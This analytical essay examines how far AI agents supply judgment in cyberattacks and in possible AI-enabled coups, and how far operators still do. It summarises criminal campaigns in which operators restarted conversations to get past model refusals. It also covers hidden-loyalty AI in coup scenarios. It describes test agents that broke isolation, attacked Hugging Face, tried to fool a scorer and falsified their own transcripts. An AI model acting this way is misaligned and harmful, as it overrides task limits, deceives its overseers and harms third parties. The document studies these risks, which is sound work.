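| DeepSeek agent | The agent | The agent | The agent | Nothing confirmed |
| BOSSAI | The operator | Unclear | Unclear | Medical, personal and telephone records |
| Telecom attack | The operator | The agent | The operator, at least partly | Access to the provider's network |
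| Cairn campaign | The operator chose the kind of site | The agents | Unclear | Access to more than 100 websites |

### Orders of a few words

Aur0ra's hackers gave terse orders, such as "Find any working passwords". This order required little judgment from the agent, because it could test whether a password worked and the hackers didn't care whose it was. The hackers still decided what to look for next. When the agent refused a request, they usually restarted the conversation and insisted that the attack was only a test.

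Eyal Sela of Gambit estimated that the agent made the hackers 30 to 50% faster. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast AI would need to take over only 23 to 33% of the work to produce that speed-up (1 − 1/1.3 and 1 − 1/1.5), and a slower one more. The estimate is rough, and Reuters couldn't establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins. The gang appears to have claimed at least 20 victims in all, according to Mediafax's *Hackeri vorbitori de rusă au păcălit un agent AI*, but it isn't clear how many of those attacks involved AI.

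The operator who attacked the telecommunications provider sent messages as short as "Go on" and "Stop", but also chose the range of addresses to attack, put three internal machines off limits and asked about the agent's list of weaknesses. If someone would quickly have noticed an intruder on those three machines, the instruction to avoid them may have kept the operation going for more than two weeks. The number of words in an order is therefore a poor measure of the operator's judgment, as is the number of minutes spent on review in the GTG-1002 campaign.

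The hacker on Cairn wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters, outlining some preferred tactics. That is too short to contain the addresses of 1,200 websites, so either the hacker supplied a list separately or the agents found the sites themselves. But the hacker apparently chose to target online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that the agents were sometimes directly instructed to get credit card details or cryptocurrency.

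The BOSSAI operator had a much larger role. Some agents wrote code, others scanned websites, and others carried out the attacks. Several of the tools could run without asking for approval, but the agents didn't interact, so the operator coordinated their work. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) adds that the operator could assign tasks and monitor progress through messaging apps, and that reusable instructions carried procedures and target details from one campaign to the next.

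### Changing course after a failure

The DeepSeek agent's logs from a May 7 session show the most about how an agent handles failure, because Unit 42 recovered only one instruction from the operator in that session. The agent began with a software product that had a known weakness, found 84 installations and identified one that looked vulnerable. When the attack failed because of how the owner had configured the software, the agent decided the product wasn't worth more effort. It compared ten product families and chose one with about 647,000 installations worldwide. It then sampled around 100 of the installations in China and found three running vulnerable versions. But the attack needed a page that visitors could use without logging in, and the logs end after the agent found no such page on those three or on the 50 or more others it scanned.

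The agent was sensible to give up on the first product, but its choice of the second was weaker. It chose the second partly because of a high severity score and partly because many people had marked the attack code as a favorite online. It noticed what the attack required only after searching for targets, while an experienced hacker might have read the requirements first.

The operator did better without the agent, using conventional tools to take data from three organizations and run commands on 11 other systems. The operator also manually attacked a Malaysian government body persistently over several days, while the agent attacked Chinese systems indiscriminately. Human judgment may not explain the difference, because the person and the agent attacked different products and the agent's record covers only one session. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed narrowly and would have broken into systems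 with weaker settings. It also claims that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes, which seems too high an estimate for a search that ended with roughly 40 addresses.

Other agents recovered from failure better. One group of agents on Cairn found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a control panel and reported breaking in after hours of trial and error. This impressed Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades. When security software blocked one of the telecom agent's attempts, the agent tried something else without asking. When it lost another tool to the security software, it wrote a replacement.

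The security company Bitdefender inferred a similar division of work from the timing of an attack on British schools, with a person apparently picking the objectives and an AI agent doing the repetitive work. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* reports that the attacker repeated a command after 41 seconds, changed one part of it 49 seconds later, and 47 seconds after that switched to a different tool with a complete rewrite, faster than a person could have written it.

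AI is bad at dropping failing ideas in research. The agents' success in these cases is weak evidence that its judgment has improved in general, because much of the work they took over was already close to checkable. An agent finds out within seconds if a tool is blocked or a password is rejected.

### Unchecked results

The attackers' own records don't always show what happened. The telecom agent claimed to have reached millions of patient records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Malbear's post doesn't state whether anyone confirmed the claim with a victim, or whether the attack reached all 13 organizations the provider hosted. BOSSAI's agents made many mistakes, partly because commercial models refused to attack anyone and the operator had to use weaker ones.

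The Cairn hacker's results are better supported. Reuters identified victims from the agents' activity, and Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents. But a correct report of a break-in can still exaggerate what the attacker gained. Reuters couldn't determine how much data the hacker took. SharkNinja said the affected site contained only product support information, and Deere had found no sign that anyone reached sensitive data.

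A thief can put off much of this checking, because trying to use stolen card numbers soon shows which ones work. A government that acts on a false intelligence report may not discover the mistake until it has done damage.

### What ran without a person

On November 16, Google published a report on a system it calls exploit_agent, which investigators found on an exposed server. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes a cycle that runs without human involvement. The system compares versions of popular web software from before and after its makers announce a fix, looks for the flaw that the fix removed, writes an attack and runs it against sites.

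Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described this as an attack with no human involvement at any stage, but in the sentence he quotes, Google claims full automation only of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", meaning finding a weakness and using it to get in. Once inside, an intruder still has to decide what to take and what to do with it. The server held stolen data and separate scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, but neither Otto nor Help Net Security reports that exploit_agent made those decisions. They also don't report how often its attacks worked.

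People had also decided a lot before the cycle began. Somebody built the system, connected it to several AI models, chose popular web software as its target and set it to attack. Evidence about the victims suggests the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Notes in the configuration file were in Russian, and one described the system as a "pilot".

Finding flaws this way suits AI because the result is easy to check. Two fixes for the programming language PHP came out on October 21, and hundreds of supposed attacks on the flaws they fixed soon appeared online. Most didn't work, and security researchers had to test each one. An AI system that runs the attacks it writes can discard the ones that fail without anyone reading them.

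On November 13, the FBI issued its alert about ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's defenses. The program was released in July, and criminals have used it since at least August. The user connects an AI model and states an objective in ordinary language, and the program's agents turn it into commands with minimal further input, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

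Reports disagree about the size of another ARTEX operation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attack on customers of a cloud backup service gave access to more than 2,250 organizations' accounts. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that these were sign-in attempts, with no confirmation that they succeeded. The difference is large because software can make thousands of attempts almost for free.

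ARTEX changes who needs the judgment to organize an attack, because its users can download a framework, while GTG-1002 had to build its own. The developer withdrew the program on October 8 and said it was only for authorized testing, but copies still circulate. Researchers had counted more than 1,600 exposed control panels by early November, though nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Cisco Talos, Cisco's research group, had earlier thought that AI would still need skillful instruction and that unskilled attackers would struggle to step in when it went wrong. The detailed cases don't settle the disagreement, because few of the known operators were beginners. The Zhuhai hacker, a self-described security researcher, ran an automated news service about software flaws. Acronis's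 researchers compared the BOSSAI system to ones that many professionals try to build. In the company's announcement of its yearly report, Acronis (2026), research lead Santiago Pontiroli described the main trend as AI helping "capable operators" coordinate more of an attack.

### Many cheap attempts in place of careful choices

Fagerland estimates that the hacker on Cairn spent about $5,000 on AI, or a little over $4 for each of the 1,200 sites attacked. About one attempt in 12 succeeded, so each break-in cost about $50. That success rate may be fairly typical, since Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* reports rates of around 10% for the AI hacking tools that NorForge followed.

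If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

c/p.

An expert who picks easier targets raises the success rate, p. If p doubles from one in 12 to one in 6, the cost of a break-in falls from about $50 to $25. Each success now takes six attempts, so the $25 saved comes to about $4 per site chosen. At $50 an hour, that pays for five minutes of the expert's thought per site.

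If a skilled person instead carries out each attempt by hand in eight hours, at the same hourly rate, an attempt costs $400 and a success costs $4,800. Doubling the success rate then saves $2,400 per success, or $400 per target chosen, which pays for a full working day spent choosing that target. In both cases, doubling the success rate is worth the cost of one attempt per target chosen, so this kind of judgment becomes less valuable as AI makes attempts cheaper.

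This is why indiscriminate crime can do without much judgment. The criminal can find out which sites are weak by attacking them, and can use a spending limit to decide when to give up on each one. A wrong decision wastes a few dollars and leaves all the other sites available.

Some criminals may not pay even those few dollars. Amazon watched one ARTEX campaign that stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the AI that searched for more credentials. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes Amazon calling the operation "self-sustaining". Amazon could not verify the results the agents reported on systems it wasn't monitoring.

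Several other campaigns relied on volume. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, describes an attacker who used hundreds of agents to break into at least 440 servers running the same printing software. Cisco Talos found a list of about 170,000 web addresses, too many for people to assess one by one, on the server of a group whose work it calls "semi-autonomous". High-volume attacks still took some preparation. The attacker GreyNoise describes first built a small test network and confirmed that the attack worked there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes another attacker who assembled a set of agents and written instructions before compromising thousands of credentials in under six hours.

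The calculation ignores differences in how much break-ins are worth. A shop's payment system may be worth thousands of times as much to a thief as a page of product manuals. Judgment is still valuable when it leads attackers to richer victims, and somebody also has to turn access into money. Aur0ra listed one of its victims, an American title insurance company, on the website where it publishes stolen data, which usually means a ransom attempt failed. If break-ins become very cheap, more of the remaining difficulty will lie in extortion and selling, where established gangs have more practice than newcomers.

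### Quiet operations and chosen targets

Google observes that current attack programs "trade stealth for velocity". They leave traffic and traces in code that make them easier to catch. The FBI also considers ARTEX noisy, but warns that it may finish before defenders can organize a response.

Being noticed does little harm to a thief with 1,200 targets, but it can ruin the chances of a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry. The formula for a terrorist group that the police may shut down applies here too, with q as the chance that the ministry notices a failed attempt and locks the attacker out for good. Suppose that each attempt has the Cairn campaign's one-in-12 chance of success. The spy eventually gets in about 65% of the time if q is 5%, but only about 15% of the time if q is 50%. Both figures are optimistic, because a program that fails against a well-defended ministry once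 will probably fail for the same reason next time.

A fast attack can succeed even if it is easy to detect, as long as the attacker needs only a few hours. An extortionist who copies a customer database before anyone responds has succeeded completely, but this approach is little use to an intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's mail throughout a year of negotiations.

Yet some governments have already lost data to attackers using AI agents. The Israeli security company Dream reported that an attacker mapped 21 connected systems of Taiwan's government in about four days in July, cracked 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes "minimal human steering", while SC Media found that many security professionals stopped short of calling the attack fully autonomous.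 Taiwan's monitoring staff noticed unusual activity that same month, but the agents were fast enough, or the systems weak enough, for the attacker to take data anyway.

The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* describes another operation against a chosen government body, in which the attackers had already reached several systems when researchers at the security company Hunt.io found their server. Hunt.io also published *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), on a campaign whose targets included the historical archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party. Few criminals would target a political party's archives for money, so the choice suggests a person with a specific interest, however much of the intrusion the agents handled.

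Nicholas Butts, who directs AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, told NDTV that state attackers experimenting with AI are "still far away from the best humans". He gave no measurements, and the size of the gap between AI and the best spies is uncertain. Google expects attackers' AI tools to become stealthier and to need less human involvement.

Stealth may improve more slowly than speed because it is harder to check. An agent gets immediate feedback when security software blocks it, but it may get none when a defender is quietly watching. Attackers can partly check stealth by rehearsing against common security products, but a rehearsal can't reproduce the particular people who guard a network or show how much risk the attacker's sponsor would accept.

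### Operators who left their servers open

The five operations in the table, exploit_agent and the spying on Thailand's finance ministry all came to light because a server, folder or control panel was left open to the internet. In the Zhuhai hacker's case, the agent caused the exposure. When asked over Telegram to start a file server, it shared the hacker's entire home directory, including the target lists and its own logs. The hacker had otherwise been fairly careful, emptying folders after use and turning off some logging.

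Such cases overrepresent careless operators. They may also overrepresent heavy delegation, because agents that run an operator's systems unsupervised have more chances to make this kind of mistake. The logs also leave out anything the operators planned beforehand or discussed elsewhere, so an operation that took a week to plan can look like a single line of instructions.

Other sources of evidence miss different attackers. Anthropic has published 13,873 observations of malicious activity, but it can only observe people who use its models. The FBI and incident responders learn mostly about attacks that somebody noticed, so they hear about noisy attacks more often than quiet ones. TrendAI, another security company, recently described three cases with quite different amounts of automation, according to NDTV. One operation used 44 agents across the stages of an attack and ran the same process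 against at least 19 organizations. In the other two, human operators used AI to plan attacks or write tools.

The 2026 cases are good evidence that an operator can hand over most of an intrusion to AI and still break into poorly defended systems. They don't show how many attackers do this, or whether collaboration between humans and AI is still the most common pattern. An intelligence service that secured its servers, ran its own models and approved every step probably wouldn't appear in these records.

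## Seizing power with AI in place of subordinates

Presidents and generals who want to seize a country usually have plenty of strategic judgment. They are more likely to lack willing subordinates, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd and officials may leak the plan. In the two-threshold model, AI labor alone could make them much more dangerous.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, argues that people could seize power using AI in place of subordinates. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and their ability to refuse is a check on it. If AI did their work, that check would disappear. Davidson explained the reasoning in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan.

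### How refusal limits a leader

Davidson describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers abruptly replace the government by force. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the limits on their own power one at a time, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. His clearest example is Venezuela. Mature democracies have been quite safe from military coups but much less safe from executive ones.

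Executives and soldiers who try to seize power both need other people's help. An executive's supporters want a justification they can believe in, so the leader can't be too brazen. The US armed forces are a stronger check, because their members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. Even a successful military coup can fail later, as one did in Ghana, where discontent once grew so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government.

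Dean Ball, of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, extends the argument to money in *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay that gives only his own views. States have needed soldiers and police to enforce their orders, and taxpayers to fund them. If machines enforce the orders and data centers produce the revenue, a ruler may no longer have to bargain with the public.

Rulers also have a reason to replace subordinates who do obey. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes a trade-off between loyalty and competence. Generals who win wars are also best placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to appoint mediocre people and then govern badly. AI seems to offer dictators competence without the risk of a coup.

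### Three risk factors

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three things that would make it easier to seize power: AI loyal to particular leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

AI can be openly loyal to a leader. In Davidson's example, tension with China leads the United States to put AI into its military quickly. The president insists that the machines obey the commander-in-chief, as weapons always have. The AI does the work of soldiers and officials, while the president decides when to push the change through, how to justify it and which opponents to punish. Davidson thinks this could be enough by itself to seize power, and that it would not require AI that is brilliant at strategy, because the strategy is obvious. Since the president supplies the judgment, AI's lack of it would hardly delay the takeover.

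Hidden loyalties matter more to the head of an AI company, who has no public claim to the army's obedience. The AI would have to serve its users normally while secretly favoring the company's leader, and pass that loyalty on to any military systems it helped design. The leader would decide which employees to trust and whether to risk exposure. Davidson sees serious technical obstacles. Someone might invent a better test for hidden loyalties five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. A modern military also uses hundreds of systems, and its contractors might notice flaws in the designs.

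A hidden loyalty is also harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each person has a 5% chance of exposing it, a secret shared by five people has a 77% chance of staying hidden (0.95^5), while one shared by 200 has almost none. AI labor could therefore make hidden loyalties easier to conceal, because fewer employees would have to take part.

Exclusive access means having much stronger AI than one's opponents. The leader would use it for political advice as well as technical work, so the AI would supply some of the judgment. Davidson expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because planning lacks quick feedback. He finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough to seize power. The most obvious use of exclusive access would be to work out how to get loyal systems installed. An experienced politician would probably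 be better than a company founder at rejecting the AI's bad political advice.

### Coups as coordination problems

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh offers a different account of why people go along with a coup. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

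A simple version of the game shows why an officer's opinion of the coup may not matter much. Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that it succeeds, F the cost of having joined a coup that fails, and R the cost of having resisted one that succeeds. Joining is the safer choice when

p > F/(F + R).

If joining a failed coup is three times as bad for an officer as resisting a successful one, the officer joins once the chance of success passes 75%. The plotters therefore try to make success look certain. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact", which means bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. In Davidson's example, a plotter tells a meeting of commanders that they have all agreed, and nobody objects.

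A few loyal machines could have a large effect on such a game. In a hypothetical army of ten units, the plotter controls one. Of the other nine commanders, the first will join after seeing two units on the plotter's side, the second after seeing three, and so on up to the eighth, who needs to see nine. The last will never join. With only one unit, the plotter persuades no one. If obedient machines replace the last commander's unit, the plotter starts with two. The first commander then joins, which persuades the second, and so on until all ten units are on the plotter's side. Davidson similarly thinks that a coup could succeed if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

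The same arithmetic can work against the plotter. If the tenth unit's machines visibly defended the legal government instead, some other commanders might need to see more support for the coup before joining.

AI seems less useful for the bluff itself. Speaking from memory, Davidson described a University of Zurich experiment in which AI-written comments on Reddit ranked among the most persuasive, though Filan understood that the researchers would not publish it. Changing a stranger's opinion is also different from persuading a colonel that other colonels have defected. The colonel may know some of them personally, and once convincing fake recordings are common, a broadcast announcing victory should be less credible.

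Loyal machines would help mostly by making the plotter's claims true. But this helps only if other people believe the machines will obey, and officers may reasonably doubt that until the machines have carried out an illegal order.

Singh found a correlation between projecting control and succeeding, but this doesn't prove that the impression caused the success, because a coup that is going well for other reasons will also look inevitable. His data also end long before anyone could automate a soldier's work.

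### Blunders in administration and command

Subordinates supply judgment as well as labor. A captain facing a crowd has to decide within seconds how much force to use, and even a president who is an excellent strategist can't supervise hundreds of captains at once. Davidson expects a leader to use as little force as possible, because public support is still useful. Deciding how little is enough takes open-ended judgment. If AI is bad at this, the leader has to accept its mistakes or return command to human officers, who can refuse orders.

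A visible mistake would be most damaging early, while people are still judging which side will win. If machines attacked the wrong crowd, the plotters would no longer look in control.

An AI system could make many bad decisions and still do better than the people it would replace, though. Gunitsky quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt's description of the "crackpots and fools" whom such regimes prefer to employ.

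AI's mistakes could be more noticeable than those of human staff, however, because many offices would use the same model. Suppose that each of 1,000 offices makes a serious mistake on 1% of days. If human staff make these mistakes independently, about ten offices make one on a typical day, and the public may never see a pattern. If identical AI systems all fail in response to the same event, all 1,000 offices fail together about once every 100 days and none fail on the other days. The average number of mistakes is the same, but simultaneous failures are much harder to hide.

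*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, points out a related problem with surveillance: any system for predicting disloyalty needs a threshold for acting on its predictions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 officers are disloyal. With a low threshold, the system might catch 90 of them but also flag 2% of the loyal officers, or about 2,000 people. With a higher threshold, it might flag only 0.1% of the loyal officers, or about 100 people, but miss 50 of the disloyal ones. The ruler also gets little feedback about which threshold is better, because nobody learns whether an arrested officer would have rebelled.

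The article says that governments swing between tight and loose thresholds, citing China as an example. Even accurate surveillance can provoke resistance. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. None of these failures brought down the government, so administrative blunders may be much less dangerous to an established ruler than to someone in the middle of a coup.

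### Whether rulers would still need people

Lian (2026) objects in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI can show a government who is resisting but can't make anyone stop. Rulers still need people to do that, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a strong objection to the idea that software alone could replace a dictator's subordinates. Davidson answers that autonomous weapons would eventually do the physical work too. He concedes that picturing a robot in place of each soldier is a simplification, and that a real automated military would be a complicated mixture of systems.

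Even a fully automated force would need engineers. Gunitsky and the security researcher Bruce Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes deposed them. The engineers would decide which warnings reach the ruler, and they could delay an alert or disable a camera network while a rival acted. The ruler would have trouble catching them, because political skill doesn't help in evaluating software. When technology workers began leaving Russia in 2022, the government valued them enough to offer subsidized mortgages and deferments from conscription.

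A small group of engineers is in one way a weaker check on a ruler than a large army, because a ruler can more easily pay a few people and watch them closely. But each engineer has far more influence than a single soldier. Russia also had to favor the whole profession because it couldn't know in advance which engineers it would need.

Most autocracies would also depend on foreign companies for AI. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. Davidson thinks withholding AI from autocracies would only delay them, because China would eventually build and sell its own.

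### Legitimacy

A ruler with obedient machines might still fail if the public saw the government as illegitimate, as happened in Ghana. Davidson replies that the soldiers there needed the rest of society to keep the country running, whereas a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. That would require AI able to run much of an economy, which is far more than clearing a protest would require.

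An executive coup may avoid the problem by looking legal. Davidson thinks a robot army answering only to the president would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. Officers who would resist an open rebellion might accept a series of orders that each had a plausible legal basis. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Journal of Democracy), Singh denies that coups are making a comeback but warns that the norms against them are starting to erode.

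Opponents can use AI as well. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) argues that AI helps citizens organize and makes corruption harder to hide. Davidson responds that opponents can ask their own AI for advice, but they can't install it on the government's weapons or give it an official's legal powers.

### Timing and likelihood

The most dramatic scenarios depend on robots that no country has yet. Governments have announced ambitious plans to use AI for office work, but these have yet to produce results and would not put robots on the streets. According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years.

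*AI #194*, a November 2026 issue of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, says that many people moved their forecasts of AI progress earlier after the research organization METR reported on how fast AI is accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz thinks some of them overreacted, and that the world could still look mostly normal in 2029. Faster research also wouldn't immediately produce the factories and weapons that a robot army needs.

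Davidson's best reply to the objection about timing is that the important decisions may come long before AI systems are capable of a coup. By the time a government has automated its army and administration, it will already have settled, perhaps without meaning to, whom those systems obey in a constitutional crisis.

He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% but called the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining two necessary steps with a 40% chance each, although those odds multiply to 16%. He also said the figure should perhaps be higher because a company and a president could each attempt a coup.

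nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because governments can see a company becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it. The estimate assumes that AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Such an AI would supply strategy as well as labor, so the estimate says little about how likely a coup would be while AI could supply only the labor.

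## AI systems acting without a malicious user

A president who uses AI to seize power supplies judgment by deciding what the AI is for. In the two-threshold model, an AI system pursuing aims that nobody intended must supply the judgment as well as the labor, so weak judgment should delay autonomous misalignment more than it delays misuse.

The system would have to work out which of its aims are achievable, when to act, and how to seem harmless until then. Timing is especially hard because developers can shut it down or retrain it if it acts too early, and may replace it with a newer model if it waits too long. It can't safely rehearse, because a failed rehearsal could reveal its aims. Unlike an intelligence service, which can start another operation after losing one, an AI system that gives itself away once may face closer monitoring of every copy.

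An AI system might get around this problem by getting people to help it, making many attempts at once, following a goal or plan that a user innocently supplied, or causing harm that requires no strategy. An attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides evidence on most of these methods.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

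Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attacking agents gained control of part of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

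Nobody had asked for the attack. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness, and agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning corrects the early impression given by Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that it "wasn't trying to break things".

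Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. They spent the next several days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to try to find out how the scorer worked.

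METR thinks interest in the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing answers. It had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though the investigators didn't check the classifications carefully. OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as looking for solutions.

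OpenAI had never set up a scorer that read transcripts. According to METR, any of the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

### Which of the agents' decisions took judgment

Most of the technical progress came from work the agents could check. They could test whether a stolen credential opened an account, and an agent that found a working method could post it for others to reproduce. After one agent confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

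The agents had no quick way to test some decisions, but they made several of these quite well. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator. It noticed that too many others were duplicating work and handed out hundreds of assignments. It also had helpers find agents to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks, and they recruited agents with nearly exhausted budgets, which had the least to lose. Another agent abandoned a risky experiment minutes before submitting its answer because it estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps a 20% chance of making the answer fail.

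The decision to attack Hugging Face showed much weaker judgment. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were just looking for something interesting. The coordinator was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software it had to break into, though it acknowledged that they were probably separate. It seems to have lost interest when its helpers found no connection. Agents also predicted system resets from very little data, and one gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead.

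OpenAI says the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. METR says the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied. Both can be true if OpenAI means the objective of getting into Hugging Face. The agents succeeded at many steps they could test, but their overall plan rested on a false belief that they had no way to check.

That fits the idea that judgment lags behind technical skill, but a careful person might have made the same mistake. The belief came from a published paper and was consistent with the agents' instructions. An agent also couldn't see its score, because submitting an answer ended its run. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't establish, so they may not have had time to finish.

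The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts. They warn that the agents made errors and may have portrayed the attackers as more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

### Mistakes that people failed to act on

An AI system's poor judgment exposes it only if somebody notices its mistakes and responds. OpenAI had several chances to do so. Agents began leaving one another notes in May. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server they used to install software. The next day, staff took the server offline after finding that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI then fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on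 July 7, and a new message board appeared on July 8.

OpenAI says it next detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

Suppose an AI system makes ten visible mistakes, and people have a 10% chance of responding effectively to each one. The chance that all ten go without an effective response is about 35% (0.9^10). If people respond effectively half the time, that chance falls to about 0.1%. How much an AI system's poor judgment protects people therefore depends heavily on how well those watching it judge and respond to its mistakes.

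The agents did not hide their actions very carefully, although at least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and at least 96 succeeded in small tests of ways to falsify them. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. Their evasion was mostly aimed at whatever was blocking the next step. They also discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, which investigators could later read.

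This may show that the agents were bad at concealment, or only that their goal, a passing score, gave them little reason to hide from people. If the second explanation is right, the incident is weak evidence about how well the same models would hide a plan they expected their developers to oppose. METR also cautions that its searches could have missed more sophisticated deception.

### Persuading, hiring and deceiving people

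An AI system without a human partner could try to find one. How much judgment that person would add depends on what they know. A courier who believes a package contains medical samples can deliver it, but can't point out that the plan behind the delivery is hopeless. Someone who knows the whole plan could give useful advice, but could also expose it.

The best evidence on AI's ability to persuade people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In one, people rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The AI models still moved opinion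 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. None of the 275 human persuaders tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and were asked to donate some of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

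The AI models' advantage seems to come mainly from speed and volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and people mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An AI system could therefore be very persuasive without being good at strategy.

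Recruiting someone for a dangerous project is much harder than persuading them to give a few pence to charity. The participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake. Among those whom Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A recruit has to keep cooperating for as long as the project lasts, though an AI system could keep talking to them throughout.

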